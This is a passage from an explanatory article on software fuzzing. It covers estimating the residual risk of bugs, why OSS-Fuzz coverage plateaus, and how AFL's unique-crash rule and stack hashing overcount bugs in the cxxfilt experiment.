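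The post also argues that the probability of finding a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the program, since a new five-line Python fuzzer often finds many bugs that a sophisticated one missed over millions of runs. If so, twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. The post does not test this deduction, but it fits the model well. Running one fuzzer twelve times as long doubles its running time only about three and a half times, whereas a bug with a probability of 10⁻⁹ for one fuzzer may have a probability of 10⁻⁴ for another.

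AFL's coverage feedback also works this way, by making rare crashes like the one in the four-byte example much easier to reach. For the same reason, several practitioners who commented on Böhme and Falk's results wanted better fuzzers rather than more machines, and OSS-Fuzz developers have ways to restart discovery when it stalls. Another reader concluded instead that fuzzing every program a little is worthwhile, because the bugs that take the least effort to find come first.

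### Estimating what remains

A team whose fuzzer has plateaued needs to know whether to stop. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a method that ecologists use for a similar problem. They catch a few thousand insects in a rainforest, identify the species and estimate how many species they missed. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species can be the bug it triggers or the path it takes through the program.

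Rare species that have already turned up give the best clue to the ones that have not. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n inputs, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will show a new species is

f₁ / n.

*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of The Fuzzing Book, credits Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good with inventing such estimators and links the estimators to their work on the German navy's Enigma ciphers.

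The formula comes from imagining each of the n inputs in turn as the last one tried. That input would have revealed a new species only if none of the others belonged to the same species, which means the species was seen exactly once. So f₁ of the n inputs would have been discoveries if tried last. Strictly, this estimates the chance of a discovery after n − 1 inputs, so it is very slightly too high on average.

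Böhme tried the estimate on a week-long AFL run on the image library libjpeg-turbo, counting AFL's paths as species. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimate of one new path per 142,000 inputs, or about one every minute and a half. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and seen 95 paths exactly once, or about one new path every 15 minutes. The time since the last new path, shown on AFL's status screen, suggested the opposite trend, falling from 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark to 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark. A single waiting time depends so much on luck that it can change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

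Chao1, another formula from ecology, estimates the total number of species. If f₁ species have been seen exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, about f₁² / (2f₂) species remain unseen. At 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, so by this estimate about 1,427 were missing and the search was 77.6% complete. At 24 hours the same calculation gave 97.9%. That was too high. AFL had about 5,100 paths at 24 hours and 5,392 by the end of the week, so at 24 hours it had found at most 95% of the paths it could reach.

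AFL found no crash in libjpeg-turbo all week, but the estimate still puts an upper limit on the remaining risk. Any crash would have been a new species, so the chance that the next input crashes cannot be higher than the chance that it shows something new, which was about 8 in 10 million after 24 hours. This limit covers only the inputs AFL can generate by mutating its seeds, and an attacker with a different fuzzer would draw from a different set.

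The method needs many species to work well. In the five-bug program after ten million inputs, there is a 37% chance that the rarest bug has appeared exactly once and a 37% chance that it has not appeared at all. In the first case the estimate is 1 in 10 million, although nothing is left to find, and in the second it is zero, although one bug remains. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but that is of little use to someone with a single run. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) describes a similar effect in a simulation with 20 bugs, where the estimate stayed above zero on average even in samples that contained all 20.

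Neither formula depends on code or coverage, so both could apply to failures of a language model. Suppose reviewers draw 400 failures at random, sort them into faults, and find that 20 of the faults have only one failure each. The chance that the next failure belongs to a new fault is then about 5%, and the reviewers can expect to read about 20 more failures to find one. But the sorting has to be right. If the reviewers split one fault into many small groups, they will have too many groups of one and overestimate how much is left to find.

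### Searches that change as they go

Good-Turing assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout the search. They do in black-box fuzzing, but AFL changes them each time it saves a seed. In the four-byte example, a one-byte change can cause the crash only once LYNA is in the corpus. An estimate that includes all the earlier inputs, which could not have caused the crash, will be too low.

Such jumps also make coverage harder to forecast. Ten minutes into a run on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts for this program were within one percentage point.

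In 2018, Böhme thought the estimates held up reasonably well for AFL despite this. In 2021, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop fuzzing while the real risk was still far above the permitted level, and reaching that level could take orders of magnitude longer.

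They proposed two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts species seen exactly once since the fuzzer last added a seed, because the probabilities have not changed since then. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed, estimates the chance of a discovery from that seed, and averages these chances, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found an error in the other direction, which also affects black-box fuzzing. When the species are blocks of code, one input belongs to many species. In their example, the hundredth input to an imaginary program enters a rarely visited part and runs about a thousand new blocks. The number of blocks seen once rises from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs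 that run at least one block seen only once, of which there are three, and get an estimate of 0.03.

They compared the new count with Good-Turing on eight programs, using a version of AFL++ with coverage guidance switched off. The new count's median error was about one-fifth of Good-Turing's. On the database program SQLite, the chance of finding new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after an average of 6.4 minutes. A tester who planned to stop at that point would have stopped after 7.2 minutes using the new count, and after almost six hours using Good-Turing.

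Both methods did much worse as estimates of the chance of finding a bug. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, the new count was roughly 40 to 350 times too high, and Good-Turing was roughly 125 to 3,600 times too high. Most new code does not contain a bug, so the chance of reaching new code is a safe but very loose upper limit on the chance of finding a bug.

With coverage guidance on, the estimates of new coverage were also far off. The Reset estimator was too low on all eight programs, typically by a factor of about 2,600. Mean Local was too high by a factor of about 70, and Lee and Böhme's way of counting reduced this to about 33. The result varied between programs, from a factor of 2 on SQLite to almost 700 on JsonCpp, a library for reading data files. Lee and Böhme attribute part of the error to seeds that the fuzzer has saved but not yet used. Mean Local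 has no data on these, so it gives each one a 50% chance of leading to a discovery with the next input. An estimate that is too high wastes machine time, but a team relying on one 2,600 times too low could stop while new code is still easy to reach.

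## OSS-Fuzz: what developers change when coverage stops growing

OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that supplied most of Böhme and Falk's test programs, has fuzzed open-source software for free since December 2016. Developers or outside security researchers write the code that connects a project to a fuzzer, and add seeds and dictionaries. Google's machines then run AFL++, LibFuzzer and Honggfuzz on the project every day, using sanitizers to detect bugs, and report the bugs automatically.

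By July 2023, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix over 9,600 vulnerabilities and 30,600 bugs, according to deps.dev's *Introducing OSS-Fuzz insights*. By May 2025, the totals were over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. More than 1,300 projects now take part, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, a post by a security researcher who looks for bugs the service has missed.

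Once coverage stops growing, adding machines finds few extra bugs, so developers usually have to change something else. A coverage report helps them decide what to change. If a branch has gone one way a million times and never the other, the fuzzer is probably stuck at a check it can't pass. If whole functions have never run, perhaps the code being fuzzed never calls them. But a coverage report only shows which code has run, so it can't reveal a bug in code that runs all the time without failing.

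### Checks that mutation cannot pass

Dictionaries and recorded comparisons help AFL++ get past a fixed four-byte code, but they are much less useful when the right value depends on the rest of the input. Many file formats contain a checksum, a number calculated from the other bytes so that a program can detect damage. Almost any mutation makes the stored checksum wrong, so the program rejects the file early. A dictionary can't supply the right checksum because that number changes when the other bytes do.

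The simplest remedy is to remove the check from the copy of the program that the fuzzer runs. GitHub's researcher does this before he starts fuzzing. T-Fuzz, one of the tools Klees and colleagues surveyed, removes such checks automatically. The altered program may crash in ways the original cannot, so somebody still has to confirm each crash in the original.

Length fields cause similar trouble. Suppose a file stores the number 5 followed by the five letters HELLO. If the fuzzer inserts another letter but leaves the 5 alone, the program reads the sixth letter as the start of the next field and may reject the whole file. *FrameShift* (2025) describes a method that uses ordinary coverage feedback to find length fields and the data they describe, so the fuzzer can resize an input without breaking it. In tests that took more than 12 years of processor time, the method improved the fuzzers AFL++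 and LibAFL, sometimes raising coverage by more than 50%.

For programs that read a language such as PHP, developers can give the fuzzer a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid inputs. A rule might define an expression as either a number or two expressions joined by a plus sign. The fuzzer can then replace one whole expression with another, whereas flipping random bits would mostly produce syntax errors. However, someone has to write the grammar, and a fuzzer that follows it strictly never tests how the program handles malformed input.

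A fuzzer can also calculate an input value that satisfies a branch. In symbolic execution, a tool treats the input bytes as unknowns and collects the conditions along a path. If a branch requires 3x + 7 = 52, a solver works out that x must be 15. Klees and colleagues cite a 24-hour comparison in which AFL found 68 bugs and the symbolic execution tool angr found 16. Driller, another tool in their survey, fuzzes normally and uses the solver only for conditions that are hard to guess.

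### Code that no driver reaches

Many OSS-Fuzz projects are libraries, collections of functions for other programs to call. A library doesn't run by itself, so developers write a test driver, a short program that takes bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to one of the library's functions. If an image library has drivers only for reading files, the fuzzer won't reach the functions that write files, however long it runs.

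In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which handles video and audio on many Linux desktops and had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzz drivers, which reached about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139. The researcher also blames a false sense of security, since some developers enrol a project and then forget about it, even if it no longer compiles and OSS-Fuzz can't fuzz it.

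Even a respectable coverage figure can leave out a lot of code. Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, had 16 drivers and about 60% coverage, but the fuzzer got no feedback from several other libraries that Poppler uses. The document viewer built on Poppler also came with a library for DjVu, an older document format. The OSS-Fuzz build did not include that library, and the researcher found a critical vulnerability in it. In Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, bugs survived in the writing code because people who fuzz media software tend to concentrate on reading.

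The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released Fuzz Introspector to help developers find such gaps. At its launch, OpenSSF said that developers had to find and remove coverage "blockers" by hand, with no consistent way to do the analysis. The tool identifies functions worth connecting to a fuzzer. Korczynski and Korczynski (2023) report that it helped developers raise coverage from 20% to 80% in Liblouis, a braille translation library, and from 45% to 89% in `file`, a utility that identifies file types. These are selected success stories, so typical gains may be smaller.

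They also report that the compression library bzip2 reached 100% static reachability, meaning that the drivers could in principle reach every function through some chain of calls. GitHub gives its actual coverage as 93.03%. Actual coverage can be lower because a driver may have a route to a function but never produce the input that takes it there.

Language models seem well suited to writing drivers. A model can read a function's code and examples of its use, then draft a driver. Compiling the draft shows whether it is valid code, and a short fuzzing run shows whether it reaches anything new. But a driver that calls a function incorrectly can cause crashes that no real program would, and someone has to identify these false alarms. Google has published posts about using AI in OSS-Fuzz since August 2023, but GitHub's researcher, writing later, still expected people to write drivers for uncovered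 code by hand until AI agents could take over.

Language models can also write seeds. In *Fuzzwise* (2025), a model proposes test inputs one after another and is asked for inputs that would reach untested areas. A good seed can take the fuzzer past several checks at once, but it can't reach a function that the driver never calls.

### Bugs hidden in code that runs

Sanitizers miss some bugs, so developers can add other checks. OSS-Fuzz also reports inputs that make a program run too long or use too much memory. Google counted over 300 such reports in the service's early months, and developers fixed about three-quarters of them, although not every project regarded them as bugs. Fuzzing also found an error in how OpenSSL's arithmetic carried digits. A driver can check for wrong results, for example by compressing a file, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original.

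A better oracle doesn't help if the fuzzer never creates the conditions for a failure. GitHub's researcher gives the example of a simple web server with a function that divides by zero when a field in the request is exactly 4,312. A division by zero is easy to detect, but the function ran 1,910 times without one because the field never held that value. If the field holds a 32-bit number, a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

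Recording comparisons doesn't help here either, because the program only subtracts and divides and never compares the field with 4,312. LibFuzzer has an option that tracks values in divisions, which would work in this case. The researcher's own tool splits the possible values of a variable into ranges and treats each range as new coverage. He recommends this only for a few important variables, because it creates a huge number of apparent paths.

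If several plugins change the same data, running them in a different order can also change the result, even when the edge coverage is identical. AFL++ can reveal some of these differences by recording the chain of function calls that led to an edge, or the last few blocks before it. GitHub's researcher aims for more than 90% ordinary coverage, but considers 60% very good when the fuzzer takes this context into account.

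*Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) describes another kind of feedback, based on rules that have held in all runs so far, such as a variable always being positive. The fuzzer can then treat a run that breaks a rule as interesting. This is meant to help it explore code it has already reached. The paper also describes the opposite problem from a plateau, in which a fuzzer keeps finding new code and never examines any one part thoroughly.

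In practice, fuzzers cannot find some bugs because they limit the size of each input and how long each run can take. One bug in the XML library libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes, but AFL limits inputs to one megabyte. A bug in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger in a demonstration, but fuzzers typically allow each run only a few milliseconds. GitHub's researcher recommends code review or other kinds of analysis for such bugs.

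### Starting the search again

Klees and colleagues suggested that fuzzers might benefit from sometimes discarding part of their work and starting again, which doesn't require knowing why the search is stuck. They had noticed that no single fuzzing run on cxxfilt found all the bugs that their runs found together. SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true, have a similar problem and sometimes restart in this way. The hard part would be deciding what to keep, so that the fuzzer retains useful knowledge without returning to the same dead end.

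*Novelty Not Found* (2025) tested restarts and identified a reason they might help. Suppose two inputs reach the same new edge, and the fuzzer tries the shorter one first. It saves that input and later discards the longer one, which adds no new coverage. But if the longer input contains a text field that the shorter one lacks, it may have been only one mutation away from a buffer overflow. *Novelty Not Found* calls this effect input shadowing. After a restart, the fuzzer may try the longer input first and save it.

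Separate runs on the same program covered much the same code but ran each block a different number of times. On 15 programs, fuzzing with restarts covered more code on average, found more bugs and triggered them more reliably. Schiller's *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing* (2026) also reports that periodic restarts improved exploration and bug finding. By contrast, a comparison of AFL++ versions spanning six years showed no consistent improvement, and some versions did worse than earlier ones.

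A fuzzer can also introduce some variety without starting over. After days of growth, a corpus contains too many seeds to choose from, but restricting the fuzzer to a small fixed subset provides too little variety. *RandSet* (2026) proposes selecting random subsets of the corpus during the run.

A more drastic change is to switch fuzzers. In a blog post, Groce and Regehr say they have often seen a fuzzer find many bugs in a program, then find few new ones after developers fix those. A different fuzzer then finds many more. Restarting the same fuzzer is a smaller change because it still searches in roughly the same way.

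### Whether more coverage means more bugs

Most of these remedies aim to increase coverage, which researchers also often use to compare fuzzers. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested how well coverage works for such comparisons. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours, 20 times per combination, which took about 13 years of processor time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports. Automatic deduplication reduced these to 409 groups, and two professional software engineers reduced the groups to 235 bugs.

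Böhme and colleagues left out seven programs in which at most two fuzzers had found any bugs. On the other 17, the average correlation between the number of branches covered and the number of bugs found was 0.91, where 1 means the two always rise together and 0 means they are unrelated. They also ranked the fuzzers on each program by coverage and again by bugs. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.50, and after one hour of fuzzing it was 0.38.

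Both results can be true because the first correlation includes measurements from different times during each run. Coverage and bug counts can only go up, so both are low early on and high later. This can hide a disagreement between the two measures, as an imaginary pair of fuzzers, P and Q, shows.

| Hours | Branches, P | Branches, Q | Bugs, P | Bugs, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 8,100 | 2 | 1 |
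| 6 | 8,500 | 8,600 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 8,800 | 8,900 | 6 | 5 |
| 23 | 9,000 | 9,100 | 8 | 7 |

Across all eight measurements, the rank correlation between branches and bugs is 0.90. But at every point, Q has covered more branches and P has found more bugs, so someone who chose a fuzzer by coverage would always pick the one that had found fewer bugs. Coverage and bug counts disagreed much less for the real fuzzers, but coverage is still a more reliable guide to one fuzzer's progress than to which of two fuzzers is better.

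Böhme and colleagues also compared the fuzzers in pairs and checked whether coverage and bugs picked the same winner. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of programs on which the two measures agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of programs and would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

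They calculated κ for pairs with statistically significant differences in both coverage and bugs, and again for all pairs with a significant difference in coverage. A lower significance threshold means a difference that meets it is less likely to be due to luck.

| Threshold | κ, both significant | Programs with different winners | κ, coverage significant | Programs with different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
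| 0.05 | 0.53 | 11% | 0.37 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 14% | 0.36 | 21% |
| 0.0001 | 0.87 | 4% | 0.39 | 18% |

Agreement was strong only for the 11 of 45 pairs in which both differences were very clear. For a developer who has measured only coverage, the last two columns apply, and there the fuzzer with lower coverage found more bugs on about one program in five. Some of these disagreements may be due to luck, because many of the programs had few bugs.

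Coverage is also a poor indicator of how many bugs a fuzzer finds later in a run. The fuzzers in the study started with good seeds and reached most of their final coverage within 15 minutes, but they continued to find bugs for hours. Böhme and colleagues cite a study of random testing by Wei and colleagues in which more than half the bugs appeared during the last two-thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

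Böhme and colleagues still consider coverage an excellent goal for a fuzzer, because bugs are too rare to guide the search. They recommend comparing fuzzers on at least ten programs and reporting both coverage and bugs found. Their results come from C programs and fuzzers that use coverage feedback, so other kinds of search could behave differently.

### A line that ran five million times

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used library for encoding and decoding video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. That figure comes from Anthropic, but PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's developers had thanked the company for working patches.

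Five million runs without a failure do not rule out a rare bug. Even if the runs were independent, they would all miss a bug with a 1 in 1.7 million chance of appearing per run about 5% of the time, and a bug with a one-in-a-billion chance about 99.5% of the time. Fuzzing runs are far from independent because many inputs are near-copies of each other, and they can all miss a bug if they lack the same value needed to trigger it.

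To trigger a bug in a line of code, a program has to run that line with the right data and after the right earlier steps. In February 2026, Anthropic described a bug that the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in CGIF, a library for processing GIF images. The company said the bug could have gone undetected even if tests had covered every line and branch, because it required "a very specific sequence of operations" (The Hacker News, 2026).

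Claude also found a bug in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, but there the difficulty was reaching the code. According to Anthropic, fuzzers had rarely run the faulty line because an input had to meet so many conditions to reach it. Claude could read the line and suspect a mistake without needing such an input. With GhostScript, a program for processing PDF and PostScript files, SC Media reports that Claude tried fuzzing and manual analysis and found nothing. It then read the project's earlier security fixes, looked for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code, and found one.

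## The cxxfilt experiment: 57,142 crashing inputs and nine bugs

To count the bugs a fuzzer has found, researchers have to decide which crashes come from the same bug. Böhme and colleagues had two engineers correct the groups made by their automatic deduplication, but few research teams do this. Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 fuzzing papers published between 2012 and 2018. Seven used AFL's own rule for "unique" crashes, seven used stack hashes and four used other tools. Only six measured performance mainly against ground truth, a trusted assignment of each crash to its real cause.

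Klees and colleagues then tested the two popular rules on the crashes from their cxxfilt runs. They had fuzzed an old version of the utility, so they could use its developers' years of later fixes to work out which crashes had the same cause.

### Assigning each crash to a fix

In practice, a bug is whatever a single fix removes, so if the same code change stops two inputs from crashing a program, both inputs presumably trigger the same bug.

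Klees and colleagues built cxxfilt as it stood after each later change to its source files, which gave them 812 versions. They ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on every version, about 46 million runs, and recorded which ones still caused a crash. For example, if an input crashed version 300 but not version 301, they assigned it to the fix in version 301.

Memory errors don't always crash a program, so an unrelated change to the code can also stop a crash by altering the memory layout, without removing the bug. Klees and colleagues therefore built every version with AddressSanitizer and a second sanitizer for other kinds of undefined behaviour, and counted any error report from either one as a crash.

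One change can also fix several bugs at once, so the researchers read every change that had stopped a crash and judged whether it contained more than one fix. They split only one, which had imported a batch of changes from another copy of the code and contained five separate fixes. This split raised the total from five bugs to nine, so the count depends a good deal on one human judgment.

Some inputs didn't fit this scheme. The newest version still crashed on 98 of them, and another four stopped crashing after changes with no apparent connection to the crash. The researchers labelled the cause of those four crashes unknown.

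### AFL's rule for unique crashes

Zalewski's description of AFL, which survives as AFL++'s *Technical Details*, explains why he rejected two simpler rules for grouping crashes. Grouping them by the address where they happened can merge unrelated bugs, because many bugs cause crashes in the same library function, such as the one that copies text. Fingerprinting the whole list of active function calls gives one bug a huge number of fingerprints if the program can reach the faulty code by many routes, especially through functions that call themselves.

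AFL instead counts a crash as unique if its trace contains an edge that no earlier crash had, or if it lacks an edge that every earlier crash had.

Klees and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a very small program. It checks whether the input begins with the letter "a", but calls the same crashing function in either case:

```
if the first letter is "a":
    crash()
otherwise:
    crash()
```

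AFL counts this one bug as two unique crashes because the two kinds of input reach it through different branches.

A program with more branches can produce more duplicates, although AFL's rule limits them. Suppose a program reads ten independent yes-or-no settings and then always crashes at the same line. The settings have 1,024 combinations, but AFL reports at most 11 unique crashes. The first crash covers one value of each setting, and each later unique crash must include at least one of the other ten values for the first time.

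After the first crash, each edge can make at most one later crash unique. An edge that was in the first crash does this the first time a later crash lacks it, and any other edge does it the first time it appears in a crash. The total therefore can't exceed the number of edges plus one. Zalewski called this a "very strong self-limiting effect", but the limit grows with the size of the program, so a program with thousands of edges and one bug can still produce thousands of unique crashes.

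### Stack hashes

A stack hash uses only the most recent function calls, typically three to five. If a bug always crashes the program in the same function, reached through the same few calls, all its crashes get the same hash.

Choosing how many calls to include is difficult. In another small program from Klees and colleagues, the function `format` damages some text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two functions, `f` and `g`, call `format`. Suppose a second buggy function, `load`, damages text in its own way and also passes it to `prepare`. The function `h` calls `load`, and the main program calls `f`, `g` and `h`.

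| Calls in the hash | Crash through f | Crash through g | Crash through h | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | output, prepare | output, prepare | output, prepare | 1 |
| 3 | output, prepare, format | output, prepare, format | output, prepare, load | 2 |
| 5 | output, prepare, format, f, main | output, prepare, format, g, main | output, prepare, load, h, main | 3 |

Using three calls correctly separates the program's two bugs. Using two merges them, and using five splits the one in `format`. But if there were another function between `prepare` and `output`, using three would merge the bugs too, so no number works for every program, or even for every bug in one program.

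Sometimes the calls on the list have nothing to do with the bug. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzing firmware (the software built into devices), gives the example of a crash in an interrupt handler, a function that runs when the hardware sends a signal. The signal can arrive at almost any point in the program, so the same bug can produce different lists of calls.

### Counting the same crashes three ways

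For the cxxfilt experiment, Klees and colleagues hashed the top three calls from AddressSanitizer's reports. They labelled the nine bugs A to I.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Share of inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes also found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 54.5% | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 22.2% | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 21.2% | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1.0% | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 0.4% | 15 | 14 |
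| A | 228 | 0.4% | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 0.2% | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 0.02% | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 0.004% | 2 | 2 |

AFL's rule had accepted all these inputs as unique. According to Klees and colleagues, that makes 57,044 unique inputs for nine bugs, or 6,339 times too many. Stack hashing reduced them to 595 hashes, still 66 times too many.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AFL because each run applied AFL's rule separately, so a crash found in 40 runs could count 40 times, whereas the researchers pooled the stack hashes from all the runs. Within a single run, they say, a bug that produced about 500 of AFL's unique crashes would produce about 46 stack hashes on average. Stack hashing therefore did about 11 times better than AFL's rule in a typical run, compared with almost 100 times better in the pooled figures.

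Stack hashing also gave some crashes from different bugs the same hash. Klees and colleagues report that about 16% of hashes were shared. This matches the table, where 96 of 591 hashes also occur elsewhere, but the table lists a shared hash under each bug it belongs to, so at most about 10% of the distinct hashes can be shared. Both of bug G's hashes also belonged to other crashes, so a tester who keeps only the first crash for each hash would discard both of G's inputs if the other crashes arrived first. In five cases, the only evidence of a bug was a single crash whose hash another bug had also produced.

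Stack hashing's effectiveness for a bug has little to do with how common the bug is. Bugs D and E caused about the same number of crashes, but D had 159 hashes and E had 15. All 568 inputs for bug H had the same hash, which no other bug shared. Bug I had only ten inputs, but no other bug shared any of its four hashes, so stack hashing would have preserved it.

Bugs B, D and E account for about 98% of the inputs assigned to the nine bugs, as can happen when some bugs are much easier to trigger than others. Every run found these three, but none found more than five of the other six. A developer reading all 57,142 inputs in random order would read about 19,000, on average, before reaching the first one that triggers G.

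### More crashes, hardly more bugs

The choice of rule can also change which fuzzer seems better. Klees and colleagues compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version that divides its effort among the seeds differently. In 24-hour runs on cxxfilt that started from an empty file, AFL recorded a median of 540.5 unique crashes and AFLFast recorded a median of 1,400.

They checked the difference with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the runs together and tests whether one fuzzer's runs tend to rank higher. For unique crashes the p-value was 10⁻¹⁰, so luck is an extremely unlikely explanation. For bugs, AFLFast was only slightly ahead, with a p-value of 0.066. If the two fuzzers were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 6.6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

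AFLFast may still be better at finding bugs, since the p-value of 0.066 is close to the threshold and more runs might settle the question. But someone who looked only at unique crashes would have thought it more than twice as good, when much of its lead consisted of repeated crashes from the same bugs. Across all the runs, the number of crashes was at best weakly related to the number of bugs. Klees and colleagues point out that a difference as small as 100 crashes versus 101 could be the difference between one bug and two.

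### Whether splitting or merging is worse

At ten minutes per group, a reviewer would need about 99 hours for the 595 stack hashes, but 90 minutes for one example of each of the nine bugs. Bug B's 362 hashes would take about 60 of those 99 hours.

Developers can avoid most of this work by fixing bugs as they go. Once they have fixed B, they can rerun the saved inputs and ignore those that no longer crash. This is the test that Klees and colleagues used, applied one fix at a time. It helps much less if a fix takes months, or if the person reviewing the crashes cannot change the program.

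Merging two bugs is harder to notice. A reviewer who sees fifty similar reports will probably suspect that they have one cause, but won't see the crashes that were discarded. If the tester has kept every input, running them again after the first fix will reveal the hidden bug, because its inputs will still crash the program. If the tester kept only one input per group, the fuzzer has to find the bug again, which might take many runs for a bug as rare as G.

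Deleting supposed duplicates is therefore riskier than setting them aside. Storage costs very little compared with a reviewer's time, so a tester can keep every input and use a rule that merges too much only to decide which ones to read first. Researchers who only want to compare fuzzers usually don't fix bugs, though, so they don't notice either kind of mistake, and both end up in their results.

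### How far the result can be trusted

The method needs years of later fixes, so developers can't use it on new crashes. It also assumes that a bug can be defined by its fix. Klees and colleagues acknowledge that another observer might divide some fixes differently, and that the sanitizers miss some errors, so an accidental change may have been counted as a fix. The 98 inputs that still crash the newest version might come from one further bug or from several.

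Even if the real number of bugs were 90 instead of nine, AFL's rule would still overcount by a factor of more than 600. Stack hashing would overcount by a factor of about seven, so our judgment of it depends more on the real number of bugs.

A more serious limit is that the experiment covered only one program, and Klees and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same pattern holds for others. They cite a similar experiment in which van Tonder and colleagues used different programs and also found that both rules overcount. But van Tonder and colleagues produced their crashes by altering inputs that already crashed, so their numbers may not reflect normal fuzzing. *GPTrace* (2025) also found that stack hashing overcounts heavily, whereas two newer grouping methods mostly had the opposite problem of merging crashes from different bugs.

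### Whether researchers changed their methods

Klees and colleagues recommended that researchers test fuzzers on programs with known bugs, run them many times for at least 24 hours, and use statistical tests. Hicks (2020), one of the researchers, said in the talk *Fuzzing and how to evaluate it* that their paper won the US National Security Agency's award for the best scientific cybersecurity paper.

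Practice has improved only partly since then. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 56% included at least one 24-hour experiment, and 37% used the Mann-Whitney test, which none of the 32 papers in the earlier survey used. But 63% used no statistical test, and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty.

Some of the tests used too few runs to detect much. If two equally good fuzzers are run three times each, their ranked results can interleave in 20 equally likely ways. In two of these, every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other. Even that result would occur by chance 10% of the time, so a test with three runs per fuzzer can never meet the 5% significance threshold. Schloegel and colleagues found 22 papers that used the Mann-Whitney test with five runs or fewer.

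The evidence on counting bugs is mixed. In the newer review, 71% of papers compared fuzzers by the bugs they found, whereas Klees and colleagues had found that about a quarter measured bugs directly. But the two reviews may not have applied the same standard, and Schloegel and colleagues did not report how many papers still relied on unique crashes. They found that 61% used no standard benchmark. Klees and colleagues had recommended the most popular benchmark, LAVA-M, but many researchers now consider it flawed because its artificial bugs are too easy to find.

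Schloegel and colleagues also repeated some of the experiments behind MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that make a program use too much memory. MemLock's developers had claimed it outperformed other fuzzers, based partly on the number of unique crashes, as AFL counts them. Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes in three programs to their causes and found that MemLock had significantly more unique crashes than AFL but had found three bugs to AFL's four. A difference of one bug is too small to show that AFL is better, but the result leaves little support for the original claim. They suspect MemLock's crash count was inflated because the fuzzer rewards inputs that produce deeper chains of function calls, which can give one bug many different traces.

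Overcounting also creates work for people outside research. Schloegel and colleagues found six CVEs (official identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities) for one bug in mjs, a small JavaScript interpreter. The bug turned up in the MemLock experiments, and the mjs maintainers never acknowledged it. Their bug tracker appeared to be full of similar reports from fuzzers, and nobody had updated mjs for two years. Across 35 papers, researchers claimed 339 CVEs, of which developers had acknowledged 145.

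Stack-based counting is still common in 2026, sometimes with extra precautions. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests how well language models find bugs, identifies a crash by its error type and up to three function names, after removing functions that belong to the sanitizer, the system libraries or the test driver. It also runs each input three times and counts the crash only if the result is the same every time. This excludes some real bugs, such as a function that calls itself until memory runs out and stops at a slightly different place on each run.

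*Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) also counts bugs by error type and stack trace, which it describes as the standard method in the field. But it checks its results on Magma, a benchmark in which every planted bug has its own identifier, so there is no need to guess which crashes come from the same bug.

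## Compiler bugs, GPTrace and PatchIsland: better ways to sort crashes

In the cxxfilt experiment, stack hashing split crashes from nine bugs into 595 groups and still merged some of the rare bugs. Developers who need a better method can put the crashes in a more useful reading order, compare crash reports by meaning, or write a fix and check which crashes it stops.

### Ranking instead of grouping

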